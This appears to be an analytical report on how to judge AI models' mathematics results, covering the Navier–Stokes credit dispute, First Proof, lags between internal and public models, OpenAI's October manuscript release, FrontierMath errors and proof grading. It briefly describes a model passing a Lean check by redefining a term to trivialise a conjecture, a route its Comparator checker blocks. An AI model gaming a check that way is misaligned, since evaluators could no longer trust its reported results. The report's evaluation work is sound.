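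The dates do not settle whether the model was trained on the drafts. OpenAI began training it on 28 August, 13 days after the breakthrough, so the drafts already existed and could in principle have been in the training data. OpenAI's reported denial covers the two months that include the breakthrough, while Buckmaster says that drafts had gone into Codex throughout the project. It would help if OpenAI published its first prompts, with dates, and said whether any of the Codex sessions entered the model's training data. Washenko (2026), reporting on the dispute that day in *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*, called the credit for the result "murky".

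This affects what we can conclude from the proof about the model's ability, but not whether the theorem is true, since a computer has checked the proof. Finding a proof from the problem statement alone is much harder than completing one from somebody else's drafts. With FrontierMath, an evaluator can compare a model's scores on seen and held-out problems, though imprecisely. A single open problem allows no such comparison, so outsiders have to rely on the developer's account of what its model and staff had seen.

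## How far ahead of public models are internal ones?

In February 2026, OpenAI solved about five of First Proof's first ten problems and Google about six, while people using public models solved three between them. Both companies had advantages besides a better model, so we can't tell from the scores how far ahead their internal models were. The delay before release is easier to measure. In the few cases with known dates, the public waited one to four months for something comparable. In one of those cases, OpenAI had started training a stronger model before the public got the earlier one.

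### First Proof's first batch

Most of the ten problems were lemmas, smaller results proved on the way to a larger theorem. Abouzaid and colleagues kept the human proofs to about five pages because of the limits of public AI systems at the time. They posted the problems on 5 February and gave everyone until the end of 13 February to try them with any system. They asked that no human supply mathematical ideas, but did not enforce this or grade the answers.

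On 4 and 5 February the organisers tested ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. They used two prompts, one of which told the model not to search the web. They gave the models no further help, though they expected that some back-and-forth would have produced better answers.

Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that public models produced correct proofs only for problems 9 and 10. A nearly identical proof of problem 9 already existed. Tamara Kolda, who wrote problem 10, thought the best AI solution was better than the one in the answer key, but then found its main idea in an earlier paper. Most of what the models needed for both problems was therefore already in the literature.

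The models did much worse on most of the other problems. On problem 6, the question about ε-light sets of points in a graph, Gemini made some correct statements but was very vague about how to finish the proof. ChatGPT's response stated that it could not answer the question and gave only an upper bound of 1/2 on the constant, if the constant exists. Problem 3 asked for a random process with certain long-run probabilities, and the models built the process from formulas that the problem prohibited.

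Groups of amateurs and professional mathematicians then spent the week building harnesses in which several models checked each other's work. Together they solved one more problem, according to Scientific American. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto had expected roughly this result from public models, but worse results from the companies.

### OpenAI's and Google's entries

The table compares the organisers' trials with what the two companies reported later that month.

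| Problem | Public models in the organisers' trials | OpenAI's internal model | Google's Aletheia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed | Unconfirmed | No answer |
| 2 | Failed | Wrong | Correct |
| 3 | Failed | Unconfirmed | No answer |
| 4 | Failed | Probably correct | No answer |
| 5 | Incomplete | Probably correct | Correct |
| 6 | Failed | Probably correct | No answer |
| 7 | Failed | Unconfirmed | Correct |
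| 8 | Incomplete | Unconfirmed | Correct, by 5 votes to 2 |
| 9 | Correct | Probably correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Probably correct | Correct |

The two companies solved eight problems between them, at least in part, but neither solved more than six.

OpenAI posted ten proof attempts just after the deadline. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six had a high chance of being correct. On 20 February OpenAI reduced this to five, after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by mathematicians convinced it that its proof of problem 2 was wrong.

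The model was still in training that week. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, tried it on the problems over the first weekend, and it solved problems 9 and 10, the same two that public models had solved. By OpenAI's estimate, it solved at least three more as training went on, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4. Lee called it "pretty incredible to watch a model get tangibly smarter day by day".

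However, OpenAI's staff also helped the model. They sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy that had looked promising earlier. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts or, after hearing from experts, asked the model to expand or clarify parts of a proof. They also passed proofs back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. OpenAI admitted that the process was "not as clean as we would like". Its published appendix contains examples meant to imitate these exchanges, so outsiders cannot tell how much help went into any one proof.

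Google's entry was Aletheia, a harness in which one part writes a proof and another checks it. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that they pasted in the problems unchanged and that no human intervened until the proofs were finished. They emailed their solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline, which Abouzaid later confirmed.

Aletheia's score of six out of ten combined the results of two versions. Version A ran on the same base model as the February 2026 release of Gemini 3 Deep Think, and version B ran on a base model from January. Both answered the same six problems and declined to answer the other four. A got four right and B got five. Google's researchers used their own expertise to choose the better solution to each problem, which raised the score to six.

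Google also arranged the grading, asking at least two academic mathematicians about each problem, some of them partly affiliated with Google. A proof counted as correct if a journal could publish it after minor revisions. The graders disagreed only about problem 8, which asks whether a certain kind of surface made of flat faces can always be smoothed. Two of the seven experts thought B's proof was too vague to count, though nobody found an outright error in it.

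### Why the companies did better

Scientific American suggested unreleased models, better harnesses and undisclosed human help as possible explanations. Computation and grading may also have mattered. Ten problems are too few to separate all these causes, but some are more likely than others given the two companies' accounts.

Much of Google's lead came from its harness. Version A solved four problems, compared with two in the organisers' trials, even though it used a base model that Google also offered to the public. Some of that difference may come from an update to Deep Think, because the organisers ran their trials at the very start of February. But version B, which used the older base model, did at least as well as A. Feng and colleagues say they had improved both the harness and the base models since December. According to Aarhus University, the strongest current mathematics systems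 are typically harnesses built on leading models, so a company can be well ahead of the public using a model that is already on sale.

A better harness did not prevent every mistake that public models made. On problem 7, several public attempts relied on a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number found by counting the pieces of a space with alternating signs. Under this rule, a space that covers another twice has twice its Euler characteristic, but the rule can fail for spaces with infinitely many pieces. Aletheia A used the rule without checking that it applied, while Aletheia B found a valid proof. Shmuel Weinberger had listed the problem as open in a 2023 book before solving it with two colleagues, so B's proof is good evidence of ability beyond what public models showed that week.

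B's proof of problem 7 also took at least ten times as much computation as anything Google's team had previously seen Aletheia attempt. Google reported the amount only as a multiple of what an earlier proof used, so outsiders cannot work out what the proof would have cost them. Problem 10, which was easier, took much less. Two researchers solved it with the public Deep Think model by sampling several answers and combining the best parts themselves.

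OpenAI's internal model performed about as well as public ones at the start of the week and had solved five of the ten problems by the end. It improved as it was being trained, which suggests that a better model mattered more than extra attempts and staff help. But each day also allowed more attempts and gave staff more chances to point the model towards a promising strategy. A run of the final version on all ten problems without that help would have separated these effects, but OpenAI has not published one.

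Grading probably exaggerated the gap a little. The organisers judged the public models' proofs of their own problems, whereas Google chose the graders for Aletheia. On problem 8, the best public attempts failed where smoothings near the corners of the surface have to fit together with those along its edges. Abouzaid thought that a lot of extra calculation could repair them. The experts who objected to Aletheia's proof wanted more detail at the same point. The public attempts contained actual errors and Aletheia's apparently did not, but the difference between the proofs was smaller than the difference between "failed" and "correct".

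Luck could also explain some of the gap. Aletheia solved four problems that public models did not solve in the organisers' trials, and it missed none that they solved. If Aletheia and the public models were equally good, each problem that only one side solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either, so Aletheia would be the one to solve all four 1 time in 16. For OpenAI's three extra problems, the chance is 1 in 8. The scores alone are therefore weak evidence of a real gap. The best evidence is that public models made so little progress on problems such as Problem 6.

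### How long the public waits

Tests of public models are less misleading if the public soon gets models as capable as the internal ones. We can measure this delay from the day a developer announces an internal result to the day anyone can use a comparable model.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, unreleased models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Olympiad coordinators graded Google's answers. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's proofs, so its score was not official. Google released a version of its model to paying subscribers on 1 August, 11 days after announcing the result. This version was faster but reached only bronze-medal level in Google's own tests. OpenAI said it would not release a model with gold-medal ability for many months.

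OpenAI never said which product, if any, was based on the model it used for First Proof in February, only that it hoped to bring the new abilities to future public models. First Proof's second batch of ten problems gives a rough idea of the delay. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was public by 28 May, solved five of them with a single prompt each and no human help. The internal model had also solved about five in February, with human help. The two batches contained different problems, but the second was probably harder, since it allowed longer proofs and the organisers had checked its problems against newer models. A public model therefore seems to have caught up with OpenAI's February model within 15 weeks.

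The next case is clearer because OpenAI named the model. On 1 August 2026 it published ten results from an internal version of Astra, and on 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, as Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. The release came about five weeks after the announcement, and somewhat longer after the discoveries. The released version may differ from the one that found the proofs.

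| Internal model | Result announced | Comparable public model | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Olympiad model | 21 July 2025 | Weaker version on 1 August 2025 | More than 11 days |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | 19 July 2025 | Date unclear | "Many months" expected |
| OpenAI's First Proof model | 14 February 2026 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, by 28 May 2026 | Up to 15 weeks |
| Internal version of Astra | 1 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | About 5 weeks |
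| OpenAI model in training since 28 August | 8 September 2026 | Possibly GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | At least 10 weeks |

### Has OpenAI released the Navier–Stokes model?

OpenAI began training the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof six days before it released GPT-6 Astra. On 8 September, OpenAI described the new model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", which most subscribers had only just received. OpenAI was still working to release the new model on 6 October, when it published hundreds more of the model's results.

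On 3 November OpenAI published a comparison between GPT-6 Astra and what it called a newer internal model on BenchCAD 2.0, which tests engineering rather than mathematics and includes reconstructing mechanical parts in three dimensions. The internal model scored 0.875 and Astra 0.594, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI GPT 6.2 Astra疑似灰测* (2026). Some users had already noticed the name "gpt-6.2-astra" in their usage records.

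GPT-6.2 Astra came out two weeks later, on 17 November (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). It is unclear whether this is the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The timing fits, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says that it can solve extremely hard problems, though it is bad at working out what users want. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* sums up the improvements as better professional outputs, coding, computer use and efficiency at a lower cost, and OpenAI would probably have claimed more for a model that had solved a Millennium Prize problem.

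If GPT-6.2 Astra is that model, the public waited ten weeks for it after the announcement. Otherwise, the public was still waiting in early December, more than twelve weeks after the announcement.

Either way, a subscriber could not easily repeat the Navier–Stokes result, so the public could have had the same model on the same day and still been far behind. The group that found the result had about 10,000 agents working at once, and OpenAI's work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens, which would cost $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million. OpenAI also moved agents over from other problems and passed the most useful ideas from one group to another.

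Computation explains less of the October results. OpenAI estimates that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which many mathematicians could afford. The estimate leaves out the computation spent on problems the model failed to solve. Even so, if a result takes only three hours and public models cannot find it, the internal model is probably better. Running public models on the same problems for the same time, before the proofs appeared, would have shown how much better.

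### How large is the gap now?

These cases suggest that an internal model's abilities often reach the public within a few months. The usual wait may be longer, because the table includes only models whose results a developer chose to announce, and developers have more reason to announce a model they are about to sell than one they plan to keep internal.

A public model only a few months behind an internal one can also be much less capable. OpenAI announced ten results on 1 August and a solution to a Millennium Prize problem on 8 September. At that pace, a public model two months behind may be unable to solve many problems that the internal one can. If progress slows, a two-month lag will matter much less.

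The best evidence in mathematics comes from giving an internal model and public models the same problems, harness and budget. Epoch AI did this with a pre-release GPT-6 Astra on open Erdős conjectures, but Astra settled two, too few to show how much better it was than the other models, and OpenAI released it within days. Outsiders appear to have no such comparison for the internal models of December 2026. They know that OpenAI had a model well ahead of its public one in September, but not whether the lead has since grown or shrunk.

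## What can outsiders learn from a result they cannot rerun?

When OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, nobody outside the company could use the model that had written them. Mathematicians can still check whether the proofs are correct, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. To judge how good the model is, outsiders also need to know which problems it failed to solve, how much computation and human help it had, and how other models would have done on the same problems. OpenAI disclosed some of this in October, and more than it had in August.

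### Checking a proof and judging a model

The most celebrated result in the release concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros in question lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis places them all on its centre line. Leech and colleagues explain that nobody had been able to exclude zeros from more than a thin, narrowing sliver of the strip. In 199 pages, OpenAI's model excluded an eighth of the strip's width on each side. (Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis overtook this result in November.)

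Outsiders did not need the model to check the Lean result. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, so a mathematician can easily see that it matches the intended claim. Other results take more work to check. The model also wrote a 62-page proof about whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, if it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other new manuscripts in the release, so a referee has to check all three.

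OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of this kind of dependence. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but OpenAI made them a day after the release, when hardly anyone could have read much of it.

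A correct proof tells us less about a model's ability than about a human mathematician's. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who said that if a human had proved the zeta result, it would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". A mathematician can seriously attempt only a few problems of that size in a lifetime, so one success is strong evidence of ability, whereas a company can try thousands and publish only its successes.

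Outsiders would learn much more if they could rerun the model, as Epoch AI did with a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. Astra succeeded in all six attempts at one of Erdős's conjectures about graphs, but it proved another conjecture in only one of three. Adamczewski and Bloom compared the six successful solutions and, after a quick first look, counted three distinct arguments, so Astra's success did not depend on finding one particular argument. Nobody outside OpenAI can learn how often the model behind the October results succeeds or how much its solutions vary.

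### Tao's four gaps and Epoch AI's fifth

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) presents the debate about AI's mathematical ability as a sentence with blanks. Some AI tools will, "at some expense, and with some level of human supervision", accomplish some research tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. People can accept this sentence and still disagree widely, because each "some" can mean a little or a lot. A published proof shows which task was accomplished, but usually not the expense, the level of human supervision or the success rate.

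The essay, from August 2026, complains that most of the public evidence does not come from controlled experiments. Adamczewski and Bloom sort Tao's complaints into four gaps and add one of their own:

1. Companies announce successes and not failures, so nobody knows the success rate.
2. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computation they used.
3. Outsiders can't tell how far human mathematicians guided the model.
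4. It is often unclear how much of the solution was already in the literature, and so in the model's training data.
5. Nobody has tried different models systematically on the same problems (the gap that Adamczewski and Bloom added).

OpenAI's ten results of August clearly had the first gap. Willison (2026) noticed at once that OpenAI had given the cost of each solution, less than $2,000, but not how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving. A month later, theHigherGeometer passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems. If that is true and the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI paid about $1 million for ten results, or $100,000 each. The rumour may be wrong, but without the real number, outsiders can't tell whether such a result costs $2,000 or $100,000.

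### What OpenAI disclosed in October

This time OpenAI did disclose that its model had attempted about 4,000 problems and made progress on 372. OpenAI describes these figures in its announcement as "statistics about the number of attempted problems", which are less useful than a list of the problems.

OpenAI estimates that the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues convert very roughly to between $100 and $1,000. That figure excludes the problems the model failed to solve. If the model used as much computation on each of the 4,000 problems, the cost per result was about $1,100 to $11,000. The cost may be higher, because a model can stop when it has solved a problem but may keep running when it is stuck. OpenAI also says that the zeta result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it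 needed far more than three hours.

Outsiders mostly have to take OpenAI's word for how much humans helped. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports the company's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. That would leave little room for a mathematician to steer the work, but a single prompt can contain a suggested method or a useful lemma, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results. When one proof in the release depends on two others, the prompts would also help settle whether the agent found all three itself or somebody gave it those two to start from.

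Contamination is a smaller worry because the problems were open. Judging how much the model added to what mathematicians already knew is harder. The zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Still, the number theorist Frank Calegari called the theorem one that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH", meaning the full Riemann hypothesis. Combining known methods can evidently be a major advance, and experts need time to decide whether it was one in each of 372 cases.

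OpenAI's announcement does not compare the model with any other, but outsiders could make part of this comparison. They could give the 372 problems to a public model whose training data ends before October, since it cannot have learned the proofs. They would allow it the same three hours on each problem, without internet access, and count how many it solves. If Astra made as much progress on half of them, the internal model's lead would be smaller than the release suggests. The test would be somewhat unfair to Astra because it would leave out any problem that Astra can solve and the internal model could not.

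### Why 9% is not a benchmark score

The 372 results are 9.3% of the 4,000 problems attempted, but this counts every kind of progress as a success. Leech and colleagues put full solutions at 63% of the 372 and special cases at another 27%. Full solutions alone come to about 234, or 6% of the problems attempted. About 156 results, or 4%, came with a complete Lean proof.

The choice of problems matters more. An evaluator fixes a benchmark's problems before running the models, but OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems itself, and its announcement does not explain how. A developer can raise its success rate by leaving out the hardest problems, or lower it by adding hopeless ones. Leech and colleagues compare the 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The company's model presumably did not get that much worse in between, so the later list probably contained much harder problems.

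Outsiders can avoid some of this by using lists of problems that OpenAI did not write. Leech and colleagues found that the release included apparent proofs for 90 (18%) of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, although AI models produced that ranking. The 68 Erdős conjectures in Epoch AI's benchmark make a better list, because a specialist selected them in August. By 29 October, 17 of them had been solved, many of them in OpenAI's release, according to the benchmark page for Adamczewski and Bloom's study. The release therefore settled at most a quarter of that list. OpenAI may still have spent more on these well-known problems than on others.

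### OpenAI's release and AGMAI's list

AGMAI had asked developers to stop this kind of testing, but a week before the release it also set out what they should publish if they continued. The table compares AGMAI's recommendations for proofs that nobody yet understands with what OpenAI did.

| AGMAI asked developers to | OpenAI in October |
|---|---|
| Search the literature and cite earlier ideas | Promised better citations in future releases |
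| Write each proof up as a conventional paper | Promised better exposition in future releases |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions and citations |
| Name the model | Called it "an internal frontier model" |
| Publish the prompts for every result | Did so for ten |
| Summarise the model's reasoning for every result | Did so for ten |
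| Give the time and estimated cost of every result | Estimated the computation, with an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Put proofs into Lean as far as possible | Did so completely for 42%, and promised more |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Said that it had attempted about 4,000 in all |
| Explain how it chose the problems | Did not explain this in its announcement |

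OpenAI had only a week to respond to this list, which is too little time to rewrite hundreds of papers. But the prompts already existed, so lack of time is a poor excuse for withholding them. OpenAI may not want competitors to see how it instructs its models.

Lean proofs and good citations help readers check the mathematics, but readers need the prompts, costs and failures to judge the model. OpenAI mostly gave totals and averages for these. It is hard to tell from an average whether the model found a particular famous result easily or only after enormous effort.

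AGMAI does not ask for a comparison with other models, so a developer could follow its whole list and still leave Epoch AI's fifth gap open. It asks developers to say how many problems their models failed to solve, but not to name them. Naming them would let evaluators try other models on the same problems. It would also help doctoral students, who could see that a strong model had already failed on their thesis topic.

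### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark to avoid these gaps. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the ones that seemed most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open. Each problem had to be one whose solution would be good enough for a leading journal if a human had found it. The selection reflects one person's taste. For example, seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum.

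A model had one $300 attempt, lasting up to 72 hours, at each of the 68 conjectures. It worked alone and without internet access, but it had Lean, other mathematical software and a copy of 476,000 papers from before 2023. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A program called Comparator checked that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms and proved exactly the required statement. This prevents a model from passing by, for example, redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial.

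Astra's two successes at the launch in September gave it a score of 3%. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, scored zero.

One of Astra's successes was the conjecture it later settled in every attempt, which concerns infinite graphs that are almost two-colourable. If we take any n points of such a graph, we can delete a few edges and then colour the points with two colours so that no remaining edge joins points of the same colour. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi suspected that the whole graph might still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the number of deleted edges grew with n. Astra proved that if the number grows slowly enough, three colours always suffice. The solution cost $218 and took 15 hours.

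Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, which is too few to measure its success rate precisely. If we treat the 68 as a random sample of similar problems, its true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 10%. Its lead over the other models is more certain. Astra settled the two conjectures in all ten of Epoch AI's attempts on them, and no attempt cost more than $300. Another model of equal ability would almost certainly have settled both, but the other four settled neither.

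The score also depends on how much an evaluator spends. Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, and Astra settled five of the 68 conjectures at least once, or 7%. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture settled. The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each.

A low score may also understate a model's ability, since the model can find a correct argument and then reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean. OpenAI's release included results without Lean proofs, so its model did not have the same constraint.

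### Randomly sampled conjectures

Mathematicians had worked on most of Bloom's selection for decades. They also publish many conjectures that hardly anyone has tried to prove. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested models on this more ordinary kind of conjecture.

The researchers collected conjectures from preprints, most of them posted after 2 February 2026, and used language models to remove those that were not really open. From the remaining 1,924, they drew a random sample of 200, each from a different paper. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200, with access to the full paper for each and a web search tool. The conjectures it could not resolve went to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and those still unresolved went to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The two Pro models could not search the web, but they could read the earlier attempts.

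| Model | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples proposed | Proofs proposed | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | $0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | $0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | $1.71 |

Together, the models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures (about 62%). No expert checked the answers. Instead, a fresh copy of the model that wrote each answer reviewed it, and 84%, or about 105, passed, though a model may well miss its own mistakes.

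Many of the answers would have disappointed the people who made the conjectures. One counterexample was a graph with a single point, and another was the trivial group, which has only one element. The people who made those conjectures had probably meant to exclude such cases and forgotten to say so. The reviewing models classified about 60% of the counterexamples that passed from the first two rounds as ones a specialist would routinely try. Several of the proofs followed quickly from known results, and other mathematicians had already settled some of the conjectures in later preprints. Jenne and colleagues therefore warn readers not to treat their figures as rates of newly solved open problems.

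When a model could not resolve a conjecture, it typically still proved five to eight smaller statements, and its answer read as if it had almost succeeded. But the number of statements it proved did not predict whether the next model would resolve the conjecture. Partial progress can look impressive without bringing a solution closer, which is a reason for caution about the partial results in OpenAI's release.

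Random sampling meant that nobody could choose the conjectures to make the models look good or bad, so the mixture of trivial, derivative and possibly original answers is probably typical of what these models do with recent conjectures.

### Three rates that measure different things

| | OpenAI's release | FrontierMath Erdős at launch | Random conjectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | About 4,000 | 68 | 200 |
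| Who chose them | OpenAI | Thomas Bloom | Random draw |
| Model | Internal | Pre-release GPT-6 Astra | Three OpenAI models in turn |
| Cost | Roughly $100–$1,000 per average result | Up to $300 per attempt | Typically up to about $3 per conjecture |
| What counts | Full or partial result | Proof or disproof in Lean | Proposed proof or counterexample |
| Rate | 9% | 3% | 62% |

Publicly available models, at a few dollars per conjecture, had a success rate almost seven times that of OpenAI's unreleased model. The difference comes from the problems and from what counts as a success, so it doesn't show that the public models are better. Counterexamples made up 56% of the answers in the random sample but 21% of OpenAI's results, which is some evidence that OpenAI's model was working on a different kind of problem.

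We also can't conclude from the internal model's 9% and Astra's 3% that the internal model is three times as good. Counting only results with a complete Lean proof reduces OpenAI's rate to 4%, but we still can't compare that with Astra's 3%. Bloom's conjectures may be much harder than the average problem on OpenAI's list, and Astra had to write its Lean proofs within a budget of $300.

OpenAI could allow a proper comparison by publishing a random sample of the 4,000 problems, including the ones its model failed to solve, and the budget for each. In a sample of 500, the internal model would have made progress on about 46. If a public model without internet access made progress on half as many, the difference would be about three times its standard error, too large to attribute to chance. At the rough prices that Leech and colleagues give, running the public model would cost between $50,000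 and $500,000. Epoch AI has already spent over $220,000 on the Erdős conjectures.

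## What makes a mathematics test fair?

In June 2026, GPT-5.5's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 35% to 73% after Epoch AI corrected the problems, with no change to the model. Scores also depend on whether the test requires an answer or a proof, and on how much time, money and help each system gets. These factors matter equally for public and internal models.

### Faulty problems

FrontierMath's creators estimated in 2024 that about 1 problem in 20 contained an error. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably right. Epoch AI promised a thorough human review before it published new scores. The corrected version came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the changes:

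| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

A wrong stored answer lowers a model's score only if the model finds the right answer. Such errors therefore lower the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones, which makes the gap between them look smaller. On the 48 non-public problems of the original Tier 4, a model that solved every sound problem but got no marks for the faulty ones would have scored about 60%.

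The corrections explain most of GPT-5.5's rise, but probably not all of it. GPT-5.5 scored 35% on the original set (17 of 48 problems) and 73% on the corrected set (30 of 41), though The Decoder's figures put the later score nearer 75%. Even if it had failed every faulty problem before the audit and solved all 12 corrected ones afterwards, its total would have risen only to 29. It must also have done slightly better on unchanged problems, perhaps by luck.

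Errors last longer when few people can see the problems. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an early 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that one of the few public samples contained a formula that made no sense as written. The sample had been public for four months, and the poster noticed the mistake in five minutes. The contributor who wrote the problem fixed the formula, but replied that models had apparently understood the intended meaning, because some had tried approaches that gave nearly correct answers. Keeping the other problems private protects against contamination, but it leaves only Epoch AI, the contributors and OpenAI to find the mistakes.

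Using AI to find mistakes may also bias the corrected test. If reviewers look mainly at problems where the models' answers differ from the stored answer, they will miss any problem where the answers match but are wrong. The corrected scores would then be slightly too high.

Corrections should also apply equally to every model. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in how it graded one Tier 4 problem and an error in the statement of another. It could regrade old answers to the first problem, but it had to run models again on the second, and it did so only for those that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. This saved money and can't have made much difference, but weaker models were not tested on the corrected problem.

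### Answers and proofs

A model can reach a correct answer without being able to prove it. The LessWrong post argues that this made FrontierMath scores look more impressive than they were. OpenAI had reported that o3-mini solved 32% of the problems with a Python tool, but the post's author, a former Olympiad silver medallist, could not get the model to solve a single recent Olympiad problem. The post argues that when a contest asks for a number, the main idea is often obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar problems, and the difficulty lies in the calculation.

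One of the author's test questions came from a Hungarian school competition. A grasshopper jumps between positive whole numbers, landing on each exactly once. Can its jump lengths also include every positive whole number exactly once?

The answer is yes. The grasshopper can jump to a number far beyond any it has visited, then back to the smallest number it has missed. Next it jumps even further out, and from there it jumps the smallest length it has not yet used. Repeating these four jumps eventually covers every number and every length, and the long jumps never repeat a length if the grasshopper goes far enough each time. Five Hungarian students aged about 14 or 15 solved the problem, but o3-mini consistently got even the answer wrong. If the test had asked only for "yes" or "no", random guessing would have been right half the time.

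FrontierMath's answers are much harder to guess. The answer to one public problem was 281,718,171,540 before Epoch AI corrected a mistake in the problem's wording. But a model with Python can calculate small cases, find a pattern and extend it to the case in the question without working out why the pattern holds. Contributors differed in how carefully they prevented this. One who replied to the post had treated preventing it as a critical requirement, but said the problems vary greatly in how guessable they are.

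Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI replied with another explanation for the discrepancy. He said that OpenAI had obtained its high scores with far more reasoning time than users could get, and that the model often used the extra time to catch its own mistakes. The post's author accepted this as an interesting correction but still thought the type of problem mattered.

Both explanations are plausible, and later results support the distinction. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that the model set records on FrontierMath, with 29% on Tiers 1–3 and 10% on Tier 4, but reached only bronze-medal level on Olympiad proofs. In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra answered 40 of 41 Tier 4 problems correctly but failed to prove three of First Proof's ten results. This comparison is only suggestive, because the problems differ in difficulty as well as format, but Astra's 98% on Tier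 4 does not measure the share of research problems it can prove.

### Grading proofs

Proofs show more of a model's reasoning, but somebody has to judge them. Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that a main finding of First Proof's June test was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) used the referees' reports from that test to measure how well AI finds errors in proofs. The study kept only the 16 of 39 solutions where the referees agreed either that the proof was essentially flawless or that it needed major revisions. Even with experts reading every proof, fewer than half of the verdicts were clear enough for this purpose. The referees may also have agreed on some of the other 23, for instance that a proof deserved rejection.

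AI graders are cheaper than human graders but often too generous. *QEDBench* (2026) compared the two on university-level proofs and found that four AI graders inflated the average score by up to 0.18, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.36. These errors are large, given that human graders gave the best model's proofs an average of only 0.91. Barkallah and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Gemini Deep Think was only 50% accurate at grading Olympiad proofs, despite its gold medal at the 2025 Olympiad.

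Barkallah and colleagues have a language model split each proof into small parts, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, and check the parts separately. They repeat the process several times and accept a proof only if it passes every run. More runs catch more errors but also reject more sound proofs. The score therefore depends on how strict the evaluator chooses to make the checker.

A correct proof can still be badly written or fail to credit earlier work. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* separates five questions that journals ask referees and finds that a proof assistant such as Lean can answer only one of them and part of a second. Lean cannot check whether the exposition is adequate.

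First Proof graded correctness, exposition and attribution separately in October. If a pass had also required adequate citations, Astra could have passed at most four problems instead of seven, and the ProofCouncil harness at most seven instead of nine. Jiang and colleagues note in their survey that ProofCouncil received full marks for exposition on only four solutions. Faults in citation and exposition matter to a mathematician who has to learn from the proof, though not to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

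Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a success. Jiang and colleagues ran their harness, Ansatz, on First Proof's June problems after the official test. They count nine full solutions and one partial answer, to the problem about weighted coin tosses. Because First Proof had passed a partial answer to the same problem, Jiang and colleagues could reasonably claim ten out of ten, though a stricter reader would count nine.

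Even a test graded by Lean can have this difficulty. Three of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős concern the number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and Adamczewski and Bloom include a separate conjecture for each number. A proof that the answer is 5 would also disprove the other two conjectures, so one discovery could settle all three, more than Astra settled in the whole official run.

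### Time, money and attempts

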